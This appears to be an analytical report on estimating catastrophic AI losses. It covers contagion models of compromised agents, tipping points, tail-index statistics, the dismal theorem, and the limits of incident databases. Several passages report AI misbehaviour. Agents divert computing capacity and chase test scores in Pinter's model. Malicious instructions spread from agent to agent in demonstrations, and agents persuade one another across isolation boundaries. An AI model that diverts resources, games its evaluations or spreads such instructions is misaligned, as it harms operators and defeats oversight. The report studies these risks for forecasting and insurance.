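Suppose every incident costs $1 million, so single losses have no tail. With n = 0.99, about 37% of initial incidents trigger no others and cost $1 million, while 1.7% grow into clusters that cost more than $1 billion.

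A large cluster develops over time, unlike a single huge loss, so it may allow some warning. A chain of 1,000 incidents typically runs through several dozen rounds of triggering. If each round takes a week, the total climbs for about a year, and a forecaster can raise the estimated crossing hazard as the incident rate increases. But the whole chain lasts only about an hour if each round takes a minute, as it might between automated agents.

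If n is above 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs out of systems to affect. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a large random network in which a compromised agent infects each of its neighbours with the same probability. An outbreak either dies out early or reaches a share S of the whole network, where

$$S = 1 - e^{-nS}$$

The share is zero for n up to 1, but 18% at n = 1.1 and 58% at n = 1.5. A small increase in n can therefore turn minor outbreaks into ones that affect much of the network.

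Dividing agents into isolated groups lowers the branching ratio, n. When every agent is equally likely to affect every other, splitting them into four equal groups reduces n from 1.2 to 0.3, and the mean cluster then contains 1.4 incidents. Nagaraj and Lee point out gaps in this protection. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group gets around the barriers between them. Agents may also persuade one another through ordinary messages, which creates a second route between groups that share no software. In their model the branching ratios of the two routes add up, so 0.6 through software and 0.6 through messages make 1.2, which is enough for a large outbreak.

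Researchers have written malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another without human help. According to Trout and colleagues, these have only been demonstrations, and no such attack has persisted or caused a major loss.

### When a system passes a critical value

Harm could also escalate because a system tips into a different state. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to show that tipping produces heavy-tailed losses. The model has a control parameter, c, which fluctuates randomly and might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks. (Perrier calls it α, but this report uses α for the tail index.) The loss is zero while c is below a critical value, c₀. When c rises above c₀, the system jumps to a new state x, and the loss is x^p.

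In Perrier's theorem, the chance of a very large loss is practically equal to the chance that c passes c₀, and the loss has a Pareto-like tail. Whether these claims hold depends on how x behaves above c₀, and the proof mixes two opposite cases.

Suppose x is infinitely large just above c₀ and shrinks as c moves further away, in proportion to (c − c₀)^(−m). The loss is then proportional to (c − c₀)^(−mp). Leaving out constants, it exceeds y only if c lies above c₀ by less than y^(−1/(mp)). If f(c₀) is the probability density of c at the critical value, then for large y

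$$P(\text{loss} > y) \approx f(c_0) \, y^{-1/(mp)}$$

This is a Pareto tail with α = 1/(mp), even if c has a light tail. With m = 1/2 and p = 2, for example, α is 1 and the mean loss is infinite. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is strange, because the loss is largest when c barely passes c₀ and shrinks as c rises further.

Even in this case, a very large loss is much less likely than c crossing c₀. Suppose c is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length 1, a tenth of which lies above c₀. The chance of crossing is then 10%, but with m = 1/2 and p = 2, the chance of a loss above 1,000 is 0.1%.

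Now suppose that x grows in proportion to (c − c₀)^m once c passes c₀. The loss exceeds y only if c exceeds c₀ by more than y^(1/(mp)). If c has a maximum, so does the loss. The loss has a Pareto tail only if c has one, and if the tail index of c is a, that of the loss is a/(mp). If c doesn't have a Pareto tail, the loss can still have a milder heavy tail. For example, if c has an exponential tail and mp is above 1, the loss has a Weibull tail with a shape parameter below 1.

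Perrier puts both formulas for x in one equation. The proof then uses the distance y^(1/(mp)) from the case where x grows, but relies on the distance shrinking to zero as y increases, which happens only where x diverges. The theorem therefore fails as stated. A weaker result still holds. There is no loss unless c passes c₀, so the probability of a large loss is at most the probability that c passes c₀. This supports Perrier's practical advice to identify such parameters and keep them well away from their critical values.

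The paper's example of tipping also has an error. It uses a fold, in which a stable state disappears at the critical value, and describes the system as a ball rolling downhill on the curve

$$V(x) = x^3 - cx$$

The curve is flat where 3x² = c, at x = √(c/3) and x = −√(c/3), and the ball can rest in a valley at the positive solution. These points exist only when c is positive, so the stable state appears above the critical value of zero, whereas Perrier's argument requires a safe state below it. Reversing the sign of c fixes this, but then there is no valley above the critical value and the ball rolls away for ever. The formula leaves out the features that determine where a real system would come to rest and how much harm that would do.

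Pinter's model contains a fold beyond which the system moves to another stable state. Raising the weight that agents give to their test scores can push the system past this fold. With the illustrative parameters above, this weight is 0.023. If it rises slowly and the economy stays in the low-diversion state for as long as that state exists, diversion climbs from 3% to about 15%. When the weight passes 0.0272, 18% above its initial value, the low-diversion state disappears and diversion jumps to about 90%. To undo the jump, the weight would have to fall below 0.0167.

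Passing such a fold would raise losses abruptly without making them heavy-tailed, because the size of the jump depends on the distance between the two states. Early-warning tests are designed to detect changes like the gradual climb beforehand. However, Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move from one state to the other.

The parameters don't come from data either. Pinter asked leading AI models for rough estimates of realistic values. All twelve central assessments implied a single state with fairly little diversion, although more pessimistic values could produce several states.

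### What anyone could measure today

Concentration is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because model providers and cloud companies have records of who uses their services. But Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same three providers, or how agents at different companies connect to one another. An insurer could start by asking its customers which models they use and what a day of wrong answers would cost them. Their answers would give a rough value for M, the loss per deployment.

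The probability of a common shock is much harder to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and note that the entire record may contain one fleet-wide event or none. If shocks occur at a constant rate, three years without a shock are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one a year.

Estimating the branching ratio requires knowing which incidents caused which. If a hundred agents fail in the same week, we can't tell from the weekly total whether one bad update hit them all, one failure spread to the rest, or they imitated each other. According to Nagaraj and Lee, more data of the same kind won't settle this. They suggest changing which agents can contact each other and observing the effect. A company that runs a large network of agents could do this now, at least in a test environment, though the result might not apply to networks that connect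 many companies.

For common losses that depend on AI behaviour, firms could measure how much computing capacity their agents divert, and Pinter proposes collecting such data. Estimating ξ would also require observing how often diversion leads to a common loss. For tipping, measurement can't begin because Perrier leaves open what the control parameter represents in a real AI system. Until that is known, nobody can locate the parameter's critical value.

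## Statistical theory: estimating a tail from few losses

The chance that a single loss takes cumulative harm past a threshold depends mainly on the tail index, α. An analyst has to estimate α from the few large losses on record, then extrapolate to losses bigger than any of them. Twenty large losses are often too few to determine whether the average loss is finite. Treating the estimate of α as exact makes very large losses look several times rarer than the evidence supports.

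### Fitting only the largest losses

Small losses reveal little about huge ones, so the standard method, peaks over threshold, ignores every loss below a high cut-off, u, and fits a curve to the rest. (Statisticians call u a threshold, but it has nothing to do with L.) The method relies on a result from the 1970s, which Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain in a review of more than 40 ways to choose u. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high cut-off approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

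$$P(Z - u > y \mid Z > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto-like with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. The analyst usually estimates ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable, and need not assume in advance that the tail is heavy.

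This flexibility makes the estimate of ξ less precise. With k losses above u, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. Suppose a record contains 20 losses above u = $1 million and the best fit is ξ = 0.67, which means α = 1.5. The 95% interval for ξ then runs from about −0.06 to 1.40. At the lower end, losses have a maximum, and at the upper end, α is about 0.7 and the mean loss is infinite.

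### The Hill estimator

An analyst who is willing to assume a Pareto tail above u can get a more precise answer from the same 20 losses. If Z follows a Pareto distribution above u, then ln(Z/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator therefore divides each loss by u, takes logarithms, averages them and inverts the result:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{z_i}{u}$$

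A loss of $2 million adds 0.69 to S, one of $10 million adds 2.3 and one of $100 million adds 4.6. In the example, S is 13.3, so α̂ is 20/13.3 = 1.5.

The standard error is α̂/√k, or 0.34, and the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.84 to 2.16, so the data are compatible with either an infinite mean or a finite variance. If the estimate stayed at 1.5, the interval would exclude an infinite mean once the record contained 35 losses.

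Extrapolation magnifies the uncertainty. With u as the smallest loss, the chance of a loss above $1 billion, or 1,000u, is 3.2 × 10^(−5) under the Pareto formula, or about 1 in 32,000. This plug-in estimate treats α̂ as the true value. The probability is about 1 in 340 at the lower end of the interval for α and about 1 in 3 million at the upper end, a roughly 9,000-fold difference. Narrowing the interval for the probability to a factor of ten on either side of the estimate would take about 78 losses above $1 million, and narrowing it to a factor of two would take about 860.

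One very large new loss can also change the estimate a great deal, so the forecast would change most just after a disaster, too late to warn of it. If the twenty-first loss is $1 billion, α̂ drops from 1.5 to 1.04 and the plug-in probability of another loss that large rises 24-fold.

### Choosing the cut-off

In the example, u was given, but in practice the analyst has to choose it. Raising u leaves fewer losses to work with and so increases the random error, while lowering it brings in moderate losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, which biases the estimate. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least 20 or so losses above u. They also warn against using a fixed share of the data, such as the top 10%, because the share should shrink as the record grows.

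One common check uses the average amount by which losses above a level v exceed v. If the generalized Pareto distribution fits above u and ξ is below 1, this average rises linearly with v, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). In the example the slope is 2, so losses above $10 million should exceed that level by $20 million on average. Another check, the Hill plot, shows the Hill estimate for each possible k, and the analyst looks for a stretch where the estimate stays level. Such a stretch is hard to judge by eye because neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they drift together much like a random walk.

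The choice can matter even with a long record. Belzile and Davison applied most of the methods to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, collected over 139 years. Generalized Pareto fits put the 100-year rainfall level between 108 and 125 mm, although the number of observations above the cut-off ranged from 34 to 663. Methods mostly based on the Hill estimator gave levels from 48 to 348 mm. The generalized Pareto fits were more stable here, but rainfall has a much lighter tail than the example. In simulations, maximum likelihood became less accurate when ξ was 0.5 or more, which corresponds to an α of 2 or less.

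Better methods can't fully solve the problem of choosing the cut-off u. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) points out that hardly any real tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution exactly above any cut-off, so no value of u is exactly right. The sensible response is to repeat the forecast with several values of u and report how much it changes.

Some features of loss data make the Hill estimator less reliable than its formula suggests. Adding the same legal cost to every loss changes α̂ even though the tail index stays the same. Rounding also interferes with methods that compare the logarithms of neighbouring losses. Belzile and Davison suggest treating a rounded figure as a range, so "$1 million" might mean anything from $950,000 to $1,050,000.

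Dependence between losses is a bigger problem. If the 20 losses came from only five shared faults, and each fault caused its victims losses of similar size, the record would contain about as much information as five independent losses. The interval for α would run from about 0.2 to 2.8.

### Plug-in and predictive probability

The plug-in estimate of 1 in 32,000 uses only α = 1.5, although the data are compatible with many other values. A predictive probability averages over all the plausible values, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Because the probability of a huge loss rises steeply as α falls, low values of α raise the average by more than high values reduce it.

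To calculate it, the analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what α might be before seeing the data. A standard choice is a prior proportional to 1/α. The probability of the data for a given α is proportional to α^k e^(−αS), so after seeing the data the weight on each value of α is proportional to

$$\alpha^{k-1} e^{-\alpha S}$$

which is a gamma distribution. Since the Pareto probability (x/u)^(−α) equals e^(−α ln(x/u)), averaging it over this distribution gives

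$$P(Z > x \mid Z > u, \text{data}) = \left(1 + \frac{\ln(x/u)}{S}\right)^{-k}$$

For x = 1,000u, the result is

$$\left(1 + \frac{6.91}{13.33}\right)^{-20} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 1 in 4,200. This is more than seven times the plug-in estimate from the same 20 losses. Values of α below 1 have only a 5% probability given the data, but they account for more than half of the predictive probability.

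The same averaging raises the estimated chance that at least one of the next 100 losses above $1 million exceeds $1 billion from 0.3% (plug-in) to 2.1% (predictive).

The choice of prior also matters when data are scarce. A flat prior, which gives every value of α the same initial weight, would reduce the predictive probability of a loss above $1 billion from 2.4 × 10^(−4) to 1.6 × 10^(−4). This change is small compared with the sevenfold gap between either method and the plug-in estimate.

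### How often a limit fails

Suppose an insurer wants a limit that the next loss above $1 million has only a 1% chance of exceeding. The plug-in limit is u × 0.01^(−1/α̂), or $21.5 million. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, calculated how often losses actually exceed such limits.

They treat the limit itself as random, because another record of 20 losses from the same distribution would have led to a different one. Some insurers would be lucky and set their limit too high, while others would set it too low. The limits that are too low raise the failure rate by more than the others reduce it. For n losses and an intended failure rate ε, the average failure rate is

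$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{-n}$$

The formula doesn't include the true α, so the insurer can calculate the average failure rate without knowing α. The table shows the formula's results for the example, along with the limits that come from the predictive probability.

| Intended failure rate | Actual rate with plug-in limits | Plug-in limit | Predictive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
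| 1% | 1.6% | $21.5 million | $31.6 million |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | $100 million | $245 million |
| 0.01% | 0.051% | $464 million | $2.4 billion |

The rarer the event, the more the plug-in method understates its probability. When the plug-in limit is meant to be exceeded 0.01% of the time, losses exceed it about five times as often as intended.

Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that predictive limits restore the intended rate exactly if the prior is proportional to 1/α. The rate is an average over many possible records, so one insurer's limit may still be much too low. A regulator could get the same average by requiring a stricter plug-in limit, which in the example means aiming for 0.56% to achieve 1%. Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer the predictive method because it lets the regulator set one rate for every company, whatever the size of its record.

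The failure rates are the same for exponential losses as for Pareto losses, because taking logarithms turns Pareto losses into exponential ones without changing which losses exceed the limit. But correcting the error raises the limit much more for Pareto losses. At an intended failure rate of 0.01%, the predictive limit is 27% above the plug-in limit if losses are exponential, and more than five times the plug-in limit in the Pareto example.

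*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) found a similar problem with generalized Pareto tails. It simulated 50-year records averaging ten observations a year, then compared forecasts of the largest future value with what happened. Plug-in forecasts were too narrow and underpredicted the largest values. Predictive forecasts did much better.

Real forecasts are likely to be worse than these calculations suggest. Gerrard and Tsanakas assume that the analyst knows the family of distributions, and they describe their result as possibly a "best-case scenario". If losses were instead lognormal, and their logarithm had a standard deviation of 2, the Hill estimate could still be 1.5, but a loss above $1 billion would be about a hundred times less likely than under the plug-in Pareto estimate. An analyst with only twenty losses could rarely tell which family is correct.

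The estimation method matters too. When Gerrard and Tsanakas fitted Weibull distributions to ten losses by maximum likelihood, limits intended to fail 0.1% of the time failed 3.2% of the time.

If two insurers with 20 losses each pooled their data, the failure rate of a 1% plug-in limit would drop from 1.6% to 1.3%. But both would then set the same limit, so their errors would coincide. In this example the two effects cancel out, and the chance that both insurers fail stays at about 1 in 4,000. This assumes that their future losses are independent, which would not hold if their customers relied on the same AI model.

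### Why the expected loss depends on a cap

An insurer setting a price also needs the expected loss. For a loss above $1 million, the plug-in estimate is α̂/(α̂ − 1) = 3 times the threshold, or $3 million. The predictive expected loss is infinite, and would remain so even after a million observed losses, because the predictive probability shrinks more slowly than any negative power of x.

Averaging over an uncertain α still gives an infinite mean if we assume in advance that α is above 1. For a known α above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) times u, which grows without limit as α approaches 1, and the average includes values just above 1.

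A cap, H, on single losses makes the expected loss finite. If every loss that would have exceeded H counts as H, then

$$E[\min(Z, H)] = u + \int_u^H P(Z > x)\,dx$$

This gives the following values in the example.

| Cap on a single loss | Expected loss, plug-in | Expected loss, predictive |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $3.8 million |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 million | $6.3 million |
| $100 trillion | $3.0 million | $13 million |

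Raising the cap barely changes the plug-in value but more than triples the predictive value. Each higher band of loss sizes adds less to the predictive expected loss than the band below it up to about $800 million, and more beyond that. An analyst who knows nothing about losses that large therefore has to rely on an assumption about the largest possible loss.

More data raises the loss size at which the bands start to add more. With 100 losses and the same α̂, it would be about $3 × 10^20, far more than all the wealth in the world. The expected loss would then hardly depend on which realistic cap was chosen, though it would still be infinite without one.

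The chance of crossing L is easier to estimate, because a forecaster can warn of a crossing without knowing the worst possible loss. For example, the predictive probability of a loss above $1 billion is the same whether the cap is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. But anyone who sets capital by expected shortfall needs a cap. Chen and Wang note that expected shortfall can be infinite when losses have an infinite mean, and it's then unclear how much capital a company should hold under that measure.

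### The dismal theorem and its critics

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found the same problem in the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption people should give up today to have one more unit in the distant future. The answer depends on how bad the future might be, because an extra unit is worth far more to someone who is destitute.

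In the simplest version of the model, the logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, follows a normal distribution. People infer its standard deviation, s, from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. With 20 observations and a prior proportional to 1/s, the chance of a result six estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 280,000. Treating the estimated standard deviation as exact would give 1 in a billion.

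If future consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. As the logarithm of C falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, but the probability of consumption that low shrinks only as a power. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore infinite, however many observations people have. The expected loss in the example is also infinite, because the logarithm of a loss has a power-law tail too once the analyst averages over α.

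Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, and removes it by setting a minimum level of consumption derived from the value society places on its own survival. With η = 2, a value of 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at about 1% of today's level, and a value of 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1%. The dismal theorem states that as this value grows without limit, so does the amount people should give up today for a guaranteed unit of future consumption. Enough data would make the worst outcomes irrelevant if the minimum were fixed, but however much data there is, a low enough minimum lets those outcomes dominate the answer.

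The Yale economist William Nordhaus concludes in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions and does not cover many uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) separates problems in which rare events matter from problems in which no best policy exists. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. If planning for ever rarer earthquakes moves the limit to 150 metres and then hardly any further, rare events matter but the city can still choose a policy. If the limit keeps moving, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, and only this case corresponds to the dismal theorem.

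Nordhaus argues that the theorem's way of valuing disasters is unrealistic because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). If the worst outcome were extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected value would be finite. An upper limit on warming would also make it finite, and Nordhaus uses ice-core records to suggest a limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman's paper had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that nobody knows how much damage such warming would do, so a limit on temperature doesn't usefully limit harm.

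Nordhaus also compared the theorem with past economic disasters. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c^a when c is small. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if η is at least a. For the 30 largest declines since 1950 in one of Nordhaus's samples, the estimate of a was about 2.3, with a standard error of 0.43.

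Nordhaus concludes that this tail isn't heavy enough, and calculates that an exponent of 3 would require an η of at least 4. He mistakes the exponent of the cumulative distribution for that of the density, which is one lower, so the correct minimum is 3. This correction makes the evidence for his conclusion much weaker. Weitzman's η of 2 is within one standard error of 2.3, so the largest declines can't rule out the infinite case.

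Nordhaus's most practical objection is that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best, however much they add to the expected loss. A decision about AI safeguards would likewise depend on the harm they prevent, which can be finite even when the total expected harm is infinite.

Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The criticism does not refute his idea that, when data are few and losses have no known limit, the expected loss depends heavily on an assumption about the worst case.

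### Capped losses that look infinite

A record of losses may contain none anywhere near the largest possible one. The data then look the same as data from a distribution without a maximum, and the estimated α can be below 1. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to estimate the mean in this situation. They replace each loss y with

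$$\varphi(y) = u - H \ln\left(\frac{H - y}{H - u}\right)$$

For losses far below the cap, φ(y) nearly equals y. As y approaches H, φ(y) grows without limit, so the transformed losses have no maximum. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to them, then reverses the transformation to calculate the mean of the original losses. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data.

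Suppose losses above $1 million seem to follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7. The shadow mean is then about $21 million if the cap H is $1 billion, and about $186 million if H is $1 trillion. If the record has no losses near the cap, the analyst can't tell from it which value of H is right and has to get H from outside the data, for instance from a company's total value or a country's wealth.

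The mean also depends, though less, on how the analyst applies the cap. With a cap of $1 billion, the mean is about $24 million if every larger loss counts as exactly $1 billion. It is about $16 million if the analyst instead uses truncation, which assumes that no larger loss could happen and rescales the remaining probabilities. Truncation gives a lower mean here than Taleb and Cirillo's own method, although they expect it to give a higher one.

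*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to war casualties, which can't exceed the world's population, and finds a shadow mean at least 1.5 times the average in the record.

Caps on single contracts can make a reinsurer's risk look smaller than it is. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and each new contract raises the most it can lose from one event.

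### When exposure and the tail change

All these formulas assume that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones. Growing use of AI breaks part of this assumption, but a forecaster can adjust for it. The predictive chance of 2.1% in the example applies to the next 100 losses above $1 million, however long they take to arrive. They would take ten years at a constant ten a year, but less than four years if the annual number started at ten and doubled every year.

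Larger deployments may also make each loss bigger. If every loss doubles and α stays at 1.5, the chance that a loss exceeds a very high fixed level rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. An analyst who knows how deployments have grown can rescale past losses before fitting the tail.

A change in α is much harder to detect. Suppose α falls from 1.5 to 1 halfway through a record of 20 losses, perhaps because AI agents have gained access to more valuable systems. The chance that a loss above $1 million exceeds $1 billion rises about 32-fold. Yet a standard test that compares the first ten losses with the last ten would detect the change only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 95 losses in each half.

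Statisticians can let u, σ or ξ vary with time or with other measurements, such as the number of users. Belzile and Davison note that such models need a lot of data, and that statisticians usually set the cut-off fairly low when fitting them, keeping the top 10% or 20% of observations. A short record of AI losses would contain too few large ones to fit such a model well.

If the parameters keep changing, old losses gradually stop being relevant, so more data is also less likely to eventually resolve the uncertainty. Weitzman thought changing parameters were more realistic for climate change, but used fixed ones for simplicity.

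An analyst who suspects a change can drop the older losses, but this leaves a smaller sample. With only the latest ten losses and the same α̂ of 1.5, a plug-in limit with an intended failure rate of 1% would fail 2.3% of the time instead of 1.6%, and the predictive limit would rise from $32 million to $49 million.

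## Records of AI incidents: what they measure and whether they give warning

Public records of AI incidents show roughly how many incidents journalists report, but seldom how much harm each one caused. They can reveal within months that a common kind of incident has become more frequent. They give little information about the chance of one enormous loss, because severe incidents are so rare that a doubling of their rate could take more than a century to detect.

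### How incidents enter the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports, mostly from the news, of harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and all reports of the same event share one incident number. These numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index.

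Some of this growth depends on what the editors choose to look for. Daniel Atherton, who compiles the database's quarterly roundups, counted 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters in the later batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local news and work backwards. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake alert system that failed in February 2023. Counts for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

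The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* searches the news automatically and listed about 19,565 entries by early December 2026. It includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. Each entry adds one to the total, and those for 1 and 2 December include a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, fake photos that started rumours about two South Korean actors, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI might cause human extinction. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the rise in their number may come from more coverage of AI.

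The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, after a sharp increase since 2022. The total could therefore rise because of deepfakes and scams alone, whether or not coding agents or infrastructure fail more often.

The tracker also rates the severity of each kind of harm from 1 to 5, where 4 is severe and 5 is catastrophic. In a pilot study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, so the models are probably not the main problem. MIT attributes the experts'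 disagreement partly to incomplete reports and to the judgement that severity ratings require.

### Why the records don't yield a tail index

To estimate a tail index, an analyst needs comparable loss sizes, but the databases record events, and one entry can cover one victim or thousands. For example, AIID incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that used voice-changing software and took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. An analyst could count this as one loss of $28 million or as 20,000 losses averaging about $1,400. Only the first choice would add to a sample of losses above $1 million.

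Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, faced this problem when they counted conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found that the two matching AIID entries for 2024 represented two cases, while the 12 for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the 2025 entries describe individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of that year's cases must come from the other three, which are composite entries. One of these uses an OpenAI statement about its users.

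Severity ratings don't solve the problem, because the levels have no fixed distance between them. Suppose level 5 starts at r times the loss at which level 4 starts. Let N₄ be the number of incidents rated 4 or 5, and N₅ the number rated 5. If losses have a Pareto tail, then

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\ln(N_4/N_5)}{\ln r}$$

If 100 incidents are rated 4 or 5 and ten of those are rated 5, α is 2.1 when r is 3, 1 when r is 10, and 0.5 when r is 100. The same ratings are therefore compatible with either a finite variance or an infinite mean, depending on r. Disagreement between raters adds to the uncertainty. When r is 10, moving ten incidents from level 4 to level 5 would lower α from 1 to 0.7.

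Even a database with a dollar figure for every entry could make the tail of losses look heavier than it is, since journalists are more likely to cover large losses. If the chance of coverage is proportional to x^c for a loss of size x, the recorded losses have a tail index of α − c. Suppose the true α is 1.5 and a loss 100 times larger is ten times as likely to make the news, so c is 0.5. The recorded losses would then have a tail index of 1, and the mean would look infinite. This bias disappears above the size at which journalists cover every loss, but companies have reason to keep large failures quiet, which may create a bias in the other direction.

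Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, but they don't estimate α. An insurer who needs a value can use one from a related hazard, such as cyberattacks, but this assumes that AI losses behave similarly.

### Incidents per unit of use

Incident counts are more useful for estimating λ, the rate at which losses arrive, if an analyst can separate growing danger from growing use. Trout and colleagues tried to do this with two indices, and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025.

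The incident index averages four series: a count of AIID incidents that involve generative AI, a count of lawsuits, and two series from OpenAI and Anthropic on actions such as removing content, banning accounts and reporting child abuse material. The usage index averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023, or in 2024 where earlier data were missing. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its starting value.

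With any one series left out, the ratio ended between 11.2% and 30.9%. It fell in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two series. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and the incident index then rose to 145.8 because the companies' own data for 2023 are so incomplete.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single source, but they can't correct a bias that several sources share. Business spending grew 25-fold while AIID incidents roughly doubled. That could be because AI became safer per use or because journalists lost interest in routine failures. The companies' figures have a different flaw, because they include harms that the companies prevented and grow when a company gets better at detecting misuse.

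Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by about 56% a year on average. If OpenAI became better at finding violations, as it may have, then violations per message fell by more than 12%. Still, the gap between the two figures shows how much the size of the decline depends on what one counts.

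Besides the Air Canada and Google cases, Trout and colleagues cite wrongful death lawsuits, which could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, as signs that the largest losses are growing. But larger record losses don't prove that the tail has become heavier. If losses follow a fixed Pareto distribution, the largest of n losses still grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). With four times as many incidents, the largest loss would typically be about 2.5 times as large if α is 1.5, and about seven times as large if α is 0.7. The examples suggest a much bigger increase, but some of the figures are only claims in lawsuits, and Trout and colleagues chose prominent cases instead of comparing the largest loss of each year. Their argument that AI now does more consequential work is a better reason to expect larger losses.

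### Self-driving cars: news reports against mandatory ones

Researchers can check the accuracy of news-based incident counts against California's records on self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars in the state must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AIID.

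The method comes from disease surveillance, where officials have to act on incomplete data. It adjusts incident counts for reporting delays, how much AI is used and media attention, as far as the data allow. It then assigns each month to one of six phases, which run from no recorded incidents, through rapid expansion, to incidents that are rare because safeguards work.

The AIID contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly counts with the state's for January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months in this period, although the dates span only 74.) The database's counts never exceeded four, while the state's reached 22. The correlation was 0.123, so either series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. With a two-month delay, the correlation rose to 0.199, the highest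 for any delay up to six months, but it was still not statistically significant.

The two sources also rarely agreed on phase. They put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.062. When Abraham and colleagues searched both series for lasting changes in level, they found five in the collision reports and three in the AIID, and only two of the dates coincided.

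The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its series included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while the state's reports include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. News reports might track serious crashes better than all collisions. But an analyst looking for early signs of a change would also need the minor collisions, which are mostly missing from the news.

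Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by miles driven. The rate fell over time, but if the true rate were constant, a trend at least that strong would still appear more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). They conclude that the growth of testing explains the number of incidents and that the cars did not become more dangerous. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

Publicity can also make a temporary rise in recorded incidents look lasting. After fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber in 2018, the method classified self-driving incidents as rapidly expanding, but the number recorded returned to its usual level within 6 to 12 months.

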